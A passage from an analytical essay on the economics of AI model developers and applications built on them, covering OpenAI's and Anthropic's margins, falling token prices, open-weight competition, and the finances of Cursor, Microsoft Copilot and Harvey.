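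Free users are a real cost to OpenAI but account for only a minor part of its loss. For them to account for all of it, each message would have to cost OpenAI more than three cents, over twice Anthropic's list price for a short exchange with one of its expensive models. This calculation relies on an assumed number of messages, but the true number would have to be several times higher to change the result.

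Flat subscriptions could lose more money per user. If serving costs 15% of the list price, a $20 subscription covers the cost of about $133 of usage at list prices. That is around 45 of the 50-step agent jobs in the earlier example, and most subscribers would use far less. But a programmer who starts 25 such jobs every working day uses about $1,500 worth a month, which costs the model developer around $225 to serve, more than even a $200 plan brings in. Profit therefore depends on the mix of light and heavy subscribers, and agents push people towards heavier use. Anthropic has the same problem on its Max plans, but four-fifths of its revenue comes from customers whose bills rise with their use.

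Free use and heavy subscribers reduce gross profit, while research adds to the costs it has to cover. OpenAI has not published its gross margin, so the table below uses three possible values for the third quarter. It shows Anthropic's revenue after cloud providers take their share, to match OpenAI's method, and assumes that Anthropic's 85% margin still held.

| Third quarter of 2026, billions of dollars | Gross profit | All other costs | Adjusted result |
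|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13.1 | 10.6 | +2.5 |
| OpenAI, if its gross margin was 30% | 3.0 | 13.9 | −10.9 |
| OpenAI, if its gross margin was 50% | 5.0 | 15.9 | −10.9 |
| OpenAI, if its gross margin was 70% | 7.0 | 17.9 | −10.9 |

In every row OpenAI spent more than Anthropic on research, staff and marketing. It also earned far less gross profit, and unless its gross margin was above about 65%, this accounts for more than half of the difference between the two companies. That estimate depends on a weak assumption about Anthropic. If Anthropic used much of its expensive short-term computing to serve customers, its margin fell in the third quarter, and more of the difference would come from OpenAI's other costs.

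At a gross margin of 50%, OpenAI would have made a gross profit of $5 billion in a single quarter from serving its users, including free ones, so these figures don't show that chatbots lose money. But OpenAI can't yet fund a research programme of this size from its revenue, which is about two-thirds of Anthropic's.

### What one model earns over its life

Developers often answer that the yearly accounts are misleading, because they set this year's sales against the cost of next year's model. On this view each model should have its own account. The calculation is short:

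lifetime profit = (gross profit per month × months in use) − training cost

A hypothetical model that cost $4 billion to train and earns a gross profit of $0.5 billion a month breaks even after eight months. Its developer loses $2 billion if a better model replaces it after four months, and makes a profit of $2 billion if customers keep using it for a year. A developer's profit therefore depends heavily on how soon rivals, or its own next release, make the model obsolete.

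Figures for Anthropic can replace the invented ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI companies' spending, used reports in The Information to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, on revenue of $4.5 billion. These estimates rest on projections from December 2025, but their total of $6.8 billion is fairly close to the $7.4 billion or so of computing that the prospectus implies for that year. For 2026, the table uses the first half's gross profit and the estimated $6.5 billion of other computing.

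| | Gross profit per month | Cost to recover | Breaks even after | Profit after 4 months | Profit after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | $0.5 billion | $4.0 billion | 8 months | −$2.0 billion | +$2.0 billion |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $0.15 billion | $4.1 billion | 27 months | −$3.5 billion | −$2.3 billion |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $2.3 billion | $6.5 billion | 3 months | +$2.7 billion | +$21.1 billion |

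The Anthropic rows count all of a period's research computing as the cost of one model, although a developer sells several models at once and runs many experiments that never become products. They also leave out researchers' pay. Adding $4 billion for staff and other development costs to the 2026 row would move the break-even point from three months to between four and five. In practice, gross profit does not stay level either, because prices fall and customers move to newer models. The twelve-month figure for 2026 is therefore far too generous. Even so, the time Anthropic needed to recover the cost of its research computing fell from more than two years to a few months.

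### Can a developer profit on every model and still lose money?

A company can lose money while every model it trains makes a profit, if each model costs much more than the last. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and earns $3 billion in gross profit over the following year. During that year the company spends $5 billion training a successor, so it loses $2 billion. The next year the successor also earns three times its cost, $15 billion, but the company spends $25 billion on the model after that and loses $10 billion.

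A company makes money in a given year if each model earns back a larger multiple of its cost than the multiple by which training costs grow. In the example, models earn back three times their cost while training costs grow fivefold, so the company loses money.

Anthropic seems to have been near the dividing line in 2026. Its research computing in the first half ran at about $13 billion a year, 3.2 times Epoch AI's figure for 2025. Its gross profit in those six months was already 3.4 times the 2025 training bill. This favours the developers' argument. But it credits all of the first half's sales to 2025 research, and some of the models on sale must have owed a good deal to work done in 2026. Salaries, the cloud providers' cut and other costs then used up the surplus. OpenAI's public accounts don't separate training from serving, so outsiders can't run the same test on it.

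A sceptic can accept this arithmetic and still object to calling training an investment, because the word suggests that a company could stop investing and enjoy the proceeds. Without the $6.5 billion of other computing, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $5.8 billion in the first half, a margin of 36%, but its customers might not have stayed long. According to Sacra, companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new releases change which model does a job best. Anthropic's slowdown in the third quarter, when its models compared badly with OpenAI's, is consistent with this. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. If so, training the next model is an ordinary cost of staying in business, like restocking a shop.

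The sceptics are right about the present market. A developer could keep the profit from an individual model only if its rivals also slowed down or customers stopped caring about having the best model. That profit still matters because it shows that the losses come from a spending race rather than from selling answers below cost, which would increase losses with every new customer.

Cordle argues in *Token Bloat, Valuation Trap* that high token prices drive customers to cut back and low prices shrink revenue, so a developer that depends on selling tokens loses either way. In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion even after it gave up $600 million in price cuts and discounts, which means that greater usage added about $6 billion. Cordle's prediction had not come true by September, but one quarter can't settle how customers will behave over several years.

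Anthropic warns investors, in a passage that Nolan quotes, "We expect our costs will increase over time and our losses will continue." Companies going public routinely include such warnings, but this one carries some weight because computing costs grew faster than sales in the third quarter.

OpenAI is much further from breaking even. Between the second and third quarters its revenue rose by $3.3 billion and its adjusted costs by $4.1 billion, so its loss grew. Its margin still improved, because revenue grew by almost 50% and costs by only 24%. If both rates continued, OpenAI would break even in about a year, with revenue of some $49 billion a quarter. But its revenue had grown by just 18% in the second quarter, and if it returned to that rate while costs kept rising by 24%, the loss would widen every quarter.

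## What do price cuts and downloadable models do to profits?

OpenAI's route to breaking even and Anthropic's thin adjusted profit are both at risk if the price of tokens falls faster than the cost of producing them. Rival developers and open-weight models, which any company with enough chips can download and serve, both push that price down.

### The price of a fixed level of performance

List prices understate how much cheaper a given level of performance has become, because a new model at last year's price may be far better than the old one. Epoch AI therefore takes the score that an older model reached on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), finds the cheapest models that later matched it, and fits a trend to their prices. Across six benchmarks, the price of matching a past score fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year. For GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions,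 the factor was 40, so work that cost $100 would cost $2.50 a year later. These estimates stop in early 2025, and Epoch AI warns that the fastest falls were also the most recent and may not persist.

Other estimates also show prices falling, but at different rates. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the cheapest model of GPT-4's class cost about a thousandth as much after two years, a fall of roughly 32-fold a year. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, gives a fall of about 90% over GPT-4's first 16 months. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates a fall of about 600-fold from 2020 to 2026, or about threefold a year.

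Much of the disagreement probably comes from different judgements about which cheap models are equal to GPT-4. A small model can match GPT-4 on exam questions and still do worse on a long, messy job, so the benchmark figures likely overstate how fast the price of useful work has fallen. Du's figures for classes of model are closer to what a regular customer sees. The price of economy models halved about every 13 months, and that of mid-range models about every 19 months.

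### Why bills rose anyway

In 2025 customers used the savings from lower prices to buy better models. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price per token stayed roughly level that year, while the typical model in use improved from 0.30 to 0.44 on a composite benchmark index. The 2026 journal version, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, shows the same pattern. It attributes the falling prices to smaller models of equal ability, competition and more efficient hardware, according to a passage reproduced in the German blog post *LLMs werden radikal billiger*.

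In 2026, growth in the number of tokens became the main cause of higher spending. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can call models from dozens of companies through one API, the number of paid tokens grew 52-fold between early January and late November, while the average price fell by 84%, according to its *State of AI 2026* (2026). Customers therefore spent 8.4 times as much. Some of that growth must come from new customers, and much of the rest comes from agents. Accounts that behaved like agents sent 19% of tokens in December 2025 and 79% in November 2026. In October, their average request carried 86,200 tokens, against about 3,500 for accounts that behaved like people.

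The 84% fall partly reflects changes in what customers bought, so it does not mean that sellers cut their prices by 84%. In OpenRouter's breakdown, reported in 凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), 33% of the fall came from customers re-reading stored text at a discount, 28% from a move to cheaper open-weight models, and 16% from a rise in the share of input tokens, which cost less than output. Re-reading stored text also costs the seller less, so that discount need not reduce its margin. But when a customer moves to an open-weight model, the closed developer loses the whole sale.

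The philosopher Toby Ord and Epoch AI disagree about whether high bills will last. Ord has argued that newer models improve largely by thinking for longer, which adds a lasting cost to every use. Epoch AI replies that a hard task is expensive only at first, because the price of any given capability then drops quickly. Falling prices help customers whose tasks stay the same, but so far customers have kept finding harder and longer ones. Since early October, however, spending on OpenRouter has not kept pace with token use, possibly because companies have begun to watch their costs.

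### One job at several prices

The 50-step agent job from the earlier example used 3.45 million input tokens and 25,000 output tokens. The table shows what it would cost on three models, assuming that every seller charges a tenth of the normal price for re-reading stored text. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) gives the GPT-5 price and the input price of Qwen 235B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen's output price is an estimate of three times its input price, the median ratio that Demirer and colleagues found.

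Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5 and Qwen 235B, so the last two rows use what OpenRouter's customers paid in late November 2026. Closed models accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending there but only 22% of tokens. The average price across all models was $0.14 per million tokens, which implies about $0.47 for closed models and $0.05 for open-weight ones.

| Model | Price per million tokens | Date of price | Cost of the job |
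|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (leading closed model) | $5 input, $25 output | 2026 | $2.90 |
| GPT-5 (cheaper closed model) | $1.25 input, $10 output | November 2025 | $0.81 |
| Qwen 235B (open-weight) | $0.18 input, $0.54 output | summer 2025 | $0.09 |
| Average closed model on OpenRouter | about $0.47 | November 2026 | $1.64 |
| Average open-weight model on OpenRouter | about $0.05 | November 2026 | $0.16 |

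Opus 5 costs about 18 times as much as the average open-weight model, but the difference is only $2.74. If a programmer costs an employer $60 an hour, that saving disappears when the cheaper model wastes three more minutes of their time. This helps explain why programmers keep paying for expensive models. The cheaper model makes more sense when no one is waiting for the result, or when a company runs a simple job a million times.

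### Does a lower price bring in more money?

Demirer and colleagues, economists at MIT, Boston University and Microsoft, collected daily prices and token counts from OpenRouter's public pages and added benchmark scores and records from Microsoft's Azure cloud. They wanted to know whether cheaper tokens raise total spending. This happens only if the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%, is above one.

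To measure how price affects use, the economists studied open-weight models that several hosts sell at different prices. A given model is the same on every host, so differences in use from day to day should mostly reflect price. Comparing different models would not isolate the effect of price, because good models are both expensive and popular. The economists estimated an elasticity of about 1.1, so a host that cut its price by 10% gained about 11% more tokens.

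That figure is an upper limit for the whole market, because a host that cuts its price takes customers from other hosts, and those customers are not new to the market. OpenRouter also automatically steers requests towards cheaper hosts. The economists concluded that falling prices alone are unlikely to raise total spending in the short run.

Price cuts would reduce gross profit for a developer like Anthropic even if the elasticity of demand were 1.1. Suppose it has $100 of revenue at an 85% gross margin, so serving customers costs $15. If it halves its price, use rises to 2.16 times its previous level, revenue rises to $108 and serving costs rise to $32. Gross profit falls from $85 to $76. With an elasticity of 0.5, revenue would fall to $71.

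OpenRouter's figures for 2026 look very different. If the 84% fall in price alone had caused the 52-fold growth in tokens, the elasticity would be about 2.2. But better agents and new customers arrived at the same time, so both results can be right. Cheap tokens seem to matter most because they make new products possible, and those take longer to appear than the day-to-day changes the economists measured.

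### Cheaper models with a small share

Demirer and colleagues also found that open-weight models cost about 87% less than closed models with the same benchmark score. Nagle and Yue examined why so few customers chose the cheaper models. In their OpenRouter data from May to September 2025, closed models handled about 80% of tokens and earned about 96% of revenue, at roughly six times the price of open-weight models. Open-weight models reached about 90% of the closed models' score on the same PhD-level science questions. In the first half of 2025, they took an average of 13 weeks to match a new closed model on that test, down from 27 weeks a year earlier.

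To estimate the missed savings, the researchers looked each week for an open-weight model that beat a given closed model on a benchmark and cost less, then calculated the effect of moving all of the closed model's use to it. The average price would have fallen by about 70%, saving customers $24.8 billion in a market the researchers estimated at $35.1 billion in 2025.

The $24.8 billion is a rough estimate. OpenRouter handled about half a percent of that market, and its users chose a platform that makes switching easy. The calculation also assumes that a higher score means a better product for the buyer, which the buyers' behaviour puts in doubt. Nagle and Yue acknowledge this and list possible explanations, including qualities that benchmarks miss, the cost of adapting software to another model, fear of data leaks, the comfort of a known supplier, and ignorance of the alternatives, but they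 cannot tell from their data which ones apply. Whatever the reasons, the $24.8 billion was revenue that the closed developers kept.

By late 2026 the share of use had reversed. Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, runs a gateway like OpenRouter's for its customers' products. *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) gives Vercel's June figures, which the company updated for July. The August figures come from Vaughan-Nichols (2026), *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*. The last column is calculated from the two shares.

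| Platform and period | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Price of a closed token relative to an open-weight one |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, May–September 2025 | 21% | 4% | 6 times |
| Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | under 4% | about 10 times |
| Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | nearly 9% | about 6 times |
| Vercel, August 2026 | 56% | 14% | about 8 times |
| OpenRouter, late November 2026 | 78% | just over 25% | about 10 times |

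The price gap that the economists found in 2025 remains, but their finding that open-weight models have a small share of use no longer holds on these platforms. Open-weight models' share of spending has also grown. Kitson (2026) reports in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* that the average price per token on Vercel's gateway fell by 23.2% in August.

These platforms may not represent the whole market. At $0.14 per million tokens, OpenRouter's 250 trillion tokens in the last full week of November would have cost at most $35 million, little more than 1% of what customers were spending each week on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in September. But the gateways also miss a lot of open-weight use. In *How big is the open model economy today?* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert reports that one hosting company, Fireworks, serves more than 40 trillion tokens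 a day on models that customers have adapted. That is over 280 trillion a week, more than OpenRouter's entire traffic. Lambert calls all such measurements very imprecise.

### Can a model set the price without winning the customer?

Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that open-weight models limit what everyone else can charge even if they win little of the market. Hosts compete to serve the same open-weight model, which pushes its price towards the cost of computing. A closed developer can then charge no more than

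price of the open-weight alternative + value to the customer of the closed model's advantages

Suppose an open-weight model does a job for $0.20, and a closed model saves three more minutes of a worker's time than the open-weight model, worth $3. The customer will pay up to $3.20 for the closed model. When a better open-weight model narrows the gap to one minute, that limit drops to $1.20. The closed developer can keep the customer by cutting its price, in which case the open-weight share of the market doesn't change.

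Market share therefore cannot settle the argument, and neither can another calculation by Nagle and Yue. They estimated that if open-weight models vanished, their users would pay only $0.35 billion to $1.23 billion more a year. They assumed that the prices of closed models would stay the same, so the estimate leaves out the effect that Patience describes.

The limit should also affect some sales more than others. In the Toulouse economists' model, customers who get little value from AI take the cheap open-weight product, customers who get the most stay with the premium product, and the closed developer cuts its mid-range prices to keep the customers in between. Vercel's data fit the prediction about customers who get little value. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, went from under 1% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in April to second place behind Anthropic in July, mostly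 in consumer products such as personal assistants. Most of the share that Google lost went to DeepSeek.

Anthropic's accounts show little sign of a limit on profits at the top of the market. Its gross margin more than doubled, to 85%, between 2025 and the first half of 2026. Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens in April, and the later Opus 5 costs the same. Anthropic's share of OpenRouter's tokens had fallen from about 25% to 12% in a year, but Opus 4.6 still brought in more money than any other model in Codesota's ranking. In the third quarter, Anthropic earned only about 3% less than it would have without its price cuts and discounts.

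The timing weakens this evidence. Open-weight models had only 11% of Vercel's tokens in April, so Anthropic earned most of that 85% margin before the surge. Competition can also reduce a customer's bill without changing the list price, for example if a new model finishes the same job with fewer tokens. According to Anthropic's prospectus, Opus 5.5 costs 40% less per task.

OpenAI's third-quarter results fit the argument better. The company cut prices aggressively, and its loss widened even though revenue grew fast. But OpenAI may have been cutting prices to win customers from Anthropic, and a price war between two closed developers would produce much the same results. Business customers speaking at a San Francisco conference in September said that both open-source models and cheaper releases from Anthropic and OpenAI were helping them control costs, according to The Information's *Open Source,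 Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control*.

On this evidence, open-weight models already limit prices for routine work but have not yet had much effect on the price of the best coding models. How long those prices hold depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up in practice. In 2025, they matched benchmark scores in about 13 weeks. If they took Anthropic's customers as quickly, Anthropic would barely have time to earn back its research costs, which takes three to five months.

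An essay in Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, predicts that the leading developers will escape this pressure on profits. They will form an oligopoly, like today's cloud providers, and sell a product that is extremely hard to copy. The essay also predicts that open-weight models will create more value in total, but that this value will be spread thinly across many companies.

### AT&T's plan, and why few have copied it

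The telecommunications company AT&T plans to keep its employees' spending on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models flat in the coming years by using more open-weight models, such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Mark Austin of AT&T described the plan in The Information's *AT&T is Using Open Source Models to Curb Anthropic Bills*.

If the customer held its spending flat, the two developers would keep their current revenue from it, but that revenue would not grow, however much AI its employees used. Most of Anthropic's recent growth came from existing customers, so if many large customers held their spending flat, Anthropic could lose most of that growth without losing any customers.

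Most companies had not adopted open-weight models at scale by August. Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, interviewed technology executives who were mostly still experimenting. PwC's global chief AI engineer, Scott Likens, said the models were one of the top three topics with clients, but he had not seen them in use at scale. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the expense platform Ramp, described the growth in business spending on them as "marginal but meaningful". Vercel's enterprise customers were a little further along, with about one in eight running at least one open-weight model in June, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

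The executives' reasons were largely practical. A company has to choose a model and a host, test the model on its own tasks, check the download for malware and decide who is responsible for its output. That work costs about the same whether the company's token bill is large or small. A firm that spends $100,000 a year on tokens and moves half of its work to a model that costs 87% less saves about $43,500, which would not pay for one engineer. AT&T's savings could be many times larger. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, told Kulp that the most interested companies are those with heavy traffic and those in regulated industries that want to keep data on their own machines.

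Many open-weight models are Chinese, which also puts companies off. Seven of the ten most-used developers of open-weight models on OpenRouter are Chinese, and they account for 83% of the open-weight tokens there. Harman Kaur, chief technology officer of the cybersecurity company Tanium, told Kulp that the Chinese models tend to perform better but that she did not know whether to offer them to customers. AT&T avoids that problem with Nemotron because Nvidia is American. In October Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which it calls the most capable American open-weight model so far, so companies that avoid Chinese models now have a stronger alternative.

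## Can products built on another company's model keep the money?

When a supplier cuts its token prices, it immediately lowers the model bill, which is usually an embedded application's largest cost. But every competing application that rents the same model gets the same cut, and competition may soon force them all to pass the saving on to customers. Depending on the supplier is also awkward because it sets the price of the model, knows how fast each customer's usage is growing, and can launch a finished product of its own.

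### One subscription, two costs

Suppose a company sells a coding assistant for $20 a month and runs it on Claude Opus 5 at list prices. The 50-step agent job from the earlier example costs $2.90 in tokens, so $20 pays for just under seven jobs. A light user who runs two jobs a month costs $5.80, which leaves the company $14.20. A heavy user who runs 40, about two every working day, costs $116, so the company loses $96. If the rest are light users, the company loses money on the plan once more than about 13% of subscribers are heavy users.

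Anthropic could sell the same plan and spend much less to provide it. At an 85% gross margin, a job with a list price of $2.90 costs Anthropic about 44 cents. The table compares the two sellers, each with 100 subscribers who pay a total of $2,000 a month.

| Heavy users per 100 | Jobs a month | Token bill at list price | Application maker's gross profit | Anthropic's gross profit on the same plan |
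|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | $580 | +$1,420 | +$1,913 |
| 10 | 580 | $1,682 | +$318 | +$1,748 |
| 17 | 846 | $2,453 | −$453 | +$1,632 |
| 30 | 1,340 | $3,886 | −$1,886 | +$1,417 |

Anthropic makes a small profit even on a subscriber who runs 40 jobs a month. Economists call this a price squeeze, which happens when a supplier sells to the public at a price that leaves no margin for the companies buying from it. A supplier can do this without meaning to harm them, just by pricing its own product sensibly.

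An application maker can stop losing money on its heaviest users by limiting use or charging for the excess. Cursor did this in June 2025, when it replaced a monthly allowance of requests on its $20 plan with a credit for usage at the suppliers' prices. Some customers ran up unexpected bills, and the company apologised and offered refunds. Such limits also give the heaviest users a reason to switch to a product that offers more for $20.

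### Cursor's revenue and what it kept

Anysphere, founded in 2022 by four students from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes Cursor, a version of Microsoft's open-source code editor in which a language model suggests, writes and changes code. Its revenue run rate passed $1 billion in November 2025, and TechBriefly's *cursor revenue run rate reaches 2 billion milestone* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that it had doubled in three months to more than $2 billion by early March. Sacra estimates that it reached $4 billion in May, but the company has not confirmed this, and Amplifying, which tracks coding agents, marks the figure as a press report.

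Cursor's gross margin was minus 23% in the quarter that ended in January 2026, according to The Information, so it spent $1.23 on serving customers for every dollar they paid. Judging from the run rates before and after that quarter, revenue was probably a little over $0.3 billion and the cost of serving customers about $0.4 billion. In the example above, 17 heavy users per hundred produce almost the same margin.

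The true margin may have been worse. According to The Information's column, some start-ups, including Cursor, count part of their inference bill as marketing. That is somewhat reasonable when the tokens go to people on a free trial, but it raises the gross margin without changing the total loss. The same happens when a model developer moves computing costs from serving to research.

By April 2026 the margin had become slightly positive. Sacra credits the routing of requests to less expensive models when those are good enough, and greater use of Composer, a coding model that Cursor had adapted from an open-weight one. If "slightly positive" means 5 to 10%, a run rate of $4 billion left $200 million to $400 million a year to pay for some 700 employees and the training of further models.

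Large corporate buyers account for about 60% of Cursor's revenue, by Sacra's estimate. Komo's *AI Developer Tools*, a directory page and a weaker source, puts the share at 75%, although the dollar amount it gives works out at 65%. Komo also describes Cursor as losing money on individual accounts but making money on corporate ones, which typically pay around $61,000 a year. A company that buys seats for a whole engineering department pays for many people who use the product lightly, while individuals who choose to subscribe are more likely to use it heavily.

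### When the supplier becomes a rival

Cursor's API calls brought in 40 to 50% of Anthropic's revenue early on, according to an employee familiar with the numbers cited in 鲍's *AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, a Chinese account of Cursor's history. Before releasing Claude Code, Anthropic's executives privately assured Cursor's managers that it was more of a research project than a major commercial effort. A year later, Claude Code's run rate was about $500 million higher than Cursor's.

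Cursor's payments to Anthropic are not public. Even if all of the estimated $0.4 billion that Cursor spent on serving customers in the quarter to January had gone to Anthropic, it would have been between 9% and 29% of Anthropic's quarterly revenue, which was rising from $1.4 billion to $4.7 billion around that time. The upper end is too high, because Cursor also paid other suppliers and Anthropic's revenue was well above $1.4 billion by then. Cursor had become a much less important customer to Anthropic, although it still needed Claude.

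A supplier can also stop selling. 鲍 recalls that Anthropic cut off Windsurf, another coding start-up, while Windsurf was in talks to sell itself. After Claude Code took off, Cursor's managers feared the same treatment. In January 2026 its chief executive, Michael Truell, called an urgent all-staff meeting and said that the company had to develop its own model.

Some individual programmers left for Claude Code, and some announced on social media that they were cancelling Cursor. TechBriefly reports that corporate customers mostly stayed. A programmer can change tools in an afternoon, but a company has to renegotiate a contract, repeat its security checks and retrain its staff. Cursor's revenue doubled twice between November and May, even as these programmers left. Claude Code's larger effect was probably to stop Cursor from raising prices for individuals who had a good alternative.

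### What $60 billion bought

In April 2026 SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion. If it declined, it would owe Cursor $10 billion in cash and another $10 billion worth of computing. It completed the purchase on August 14, paying entirely in its own shares (Nordqvist 2026, *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*). Cursor is now a wholly owned subsidiary.

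The price was 15 times Cursor's run rate in May and at least 150 times the yearly gross profit estimated above. Cursor's owners got a high price for a business that had kept little of its revenue. SpaceX must have paid mainly for what it expected to do with the company. On the day the deal closed, Musk told Cursor's staff that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. Cursor gave SpaceX millions of programmers as users, contracts with large companies, and records of how people write and correct code. Musk had already said that a recent version of SpaceX's Grok model improved significantly after training on a lot of Cursor's data.

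The deal might also solve Cursor's cost problem. Cursor (2026) told customers that SpaceX's computing would let it build stronger models that cost less to run. When a subscriber uses Grok or Composer, no outside developer earns a margin on the tokens, and the group's costs look more like Anthropic's in the table above.

But two weeks after the sale, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would end its contract with Cursor. It proposed November 12 as the shutoff date and ruled out supplying future models in the meantime. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI gave distrust as the reason, because Musk had admitted under oath that xAI broke OpenAI's terms of service. The contract let OpenAI cancel for a limited time after a change of owner. The decision also suited OpenAI's commercial interests, since it sells Codex, a coding agent that competes with Cursor.

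SpaceX has not published separate results for Cursor since the purchase. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that revenue in its AI segment rose from $2.56 billion in the second quarter to $7.56 billion in the third. At a run rate of $4 billion, Cursor would have added about $0.5 billion in the seven weeks after the deal closed, or a tenth of the increase. The segment also leases computing to Anthropic. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* identifies Anthropic as the likely "Customer B" that supplied 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter. SpaceX therefore earns money from demand for Claude, even when programmers cancel Cursor subscriptions and use Claude instead.

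### Microsoft's 450 million seats

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams, has a list price of $30 per user a month on top of the ordinary Microsoft 365 subscription. In January 2026 Microsoft told investors that it had 15 million paid Copilot seats and more than 450 million paid commercial seats for Microsoft 365, so about one eligible user in thirty had the add-on. The number of Copilot seats has probably grown a good deal since, but even if it has tripled, nine in ten eligible users still don't have it.

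That is a low share for a company in such a strong position. Microsoft already has the contract, the billing arrangements and the trust of the IT department, and the product appears inside programs people open every morning. Many employers evidently don't think it saves a typical office worker $30 worth of time a month, or can't tell whether it does. Staff can also ask a general-purpose chatbot many of the same questions for free.

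Copilot's revenue is still large. Fifteen million seats at $30 a month would bring in $5.4 billion a year, more than Cursor's run rate in May, although discounts for large customers reduce the actual figure. Microsoft is also much less exposed to a price squeeze than Cursor was. Its agreement with OpenAI lets it use OpenAI's models in its own products until 2032, and it runs them in its own data centres, so its main cost for those models is computing. The $30 also covers a lot of use when people use Copilot for questions and drafts. At Opus 5's list prices, it would buy about 2,100 short exchanges, but only ten 50-step agent jobs.

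Microsoft faces competition from a supplier, Anthropic, too. Microsoft began offering Claude inside Copilot in September 2025 and later used Anthropic's technology in Copilot Cowork, an agent for long office tasks. Anthropic also sells its own Cowork agent and a version of Claude that works inside Excel, so Excel users can pay Anthropic directly for help with their spreadsheets.

### Harvey and the price of a lawyer's time

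Harvey, a start-up founded in 2022, sells an assistant that helps lawyers review contracts, search case files and draft documents. OpenAI's start-up fund was among its first investors. At the start of 2026, Harvey's subscriptions were bringing in revenue at a rate of about $190 million a year. In March it said that more than 100,000 lawyers used its product, and it raised money at a valuation of $11 billion. Dividing the revenue by the number of users gives around $160 a month for each lawyer, more than five times the list price of Copilot.

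This price makes the token bill much easier to cover. It would buy about 55 agent jobs a month at Opus 5's list prices, eight times as many as a $20 subscription. An hour of a commercial lawyer's time often costs a client several hundred dollars, so the firm needs to save less than an hour a month to recover the price. Harvey has not published its gross margin, and reading long case files may use more tokens than the coding example. But a flat price is safer when it is high compared with the cost of the work one person can start and check.

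Harvey's supplier, Anthropic, also entered its market, releasing a set of legal tools for Cowork in early 2026. Shares in Thomson Reuters and other legal publishers fell sharply. The following month, Harvey raised money at a higher valuation than the $8 billion of December 2025. Investors in that round apparently did not expect the new tools to take Harvey's customers, but the valuation reflects their hopes for future profits, and Harvey has not yet reported any.

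### What the application makers own

Application makers can keep some of the money if they own what Teece calls complementary assets. The most obvious one is data about customers and their work. Cursor's records of which suggestions programmers accepted were useful enough to improve a rival's model, but Cursor made most of the money from them by selling the whole company. Harvey has less freedom to use its data, because law firms must keep client documents confidential and Harvey promises not to train on them. It also needed an agreement with LexisNexis to give its users access to that publisher's legal database. Microsoft stores employers' email and files but does not own them, and employers can let Claude read them through a connector.

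The second possible advantage is a place in the customer's daily workflow. This protected Cursor less than it might have expected. A code editor is useful to someone who reads and writes code line by line, but an agent that does the whole task gives the user less reason to care which editor is open. Claude Code originally ran in a plain text window with no editor. Harvey's position looks stronger because, besides good answers, a law firm needs to control who may see which client's files, and its lawyers need to trace each statement back to a source. A model developer can build these features too, but it has to do so for one profession at a time, and its many other products compete for the same engineers.

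Distribution has worked best for Microsoft, where even a small share of customers is worth billions. It also explains why Cursor's corporate accounts held up better than its individual ones. But model developers are catching up, and Anthropic and OpenAI now sell to many of the same IT departments as Microsoft and Cursor.

Finally, an application maker can change models when a better or cheaper one appears, while Anthropic has no incentive to recommend Google's model. All three companies have used this freedom. Cursor improved its margin by moving work to cheaper models, and Harvey, which began with OpenAI, added models from Anthropic and Google in 2025. But an application maker can use only the models that developers are willing to sell to it. Windsurf lost access to Claude during sale talks, and Cursor faced losing OpenAI's models after its own sale. A neutral company with several suppliers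 can bargain by threatening to switch, but it loses much of that power if one of them, or a competitor, buys it.

Of the four advantages, distribution has earned the most revenue so far, and the ability to switch models has reduced costs the most. No application maker has yet published a profit figure from either that can be compared with Anthropic's 85% gross margin. Microsoft doesn't report Copilot's costs separately.

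### How spending divides between applications and models

The best-known estimate for the whole market comes from *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025), for which the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures surveyed about 500 American decision-makers. Menlo estimated that companies spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025, with $19 billion going to applications and $18 billion to infrastructure, including $12.5 billion for access to models through APIs. Applications therefore took about 60% of the combined spending on applications and model access.

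That division overstates what application makers keep, because part of their revenue goes to model developers. If they spent 40 cents of each dollar on models, they would pay model developers $7.6 billion of the $19 billion and keep $11.4 billion. Menlo's $12.5 billion may already include some or all of that $7.6 billion, in which case adding the two categories counts it twice.

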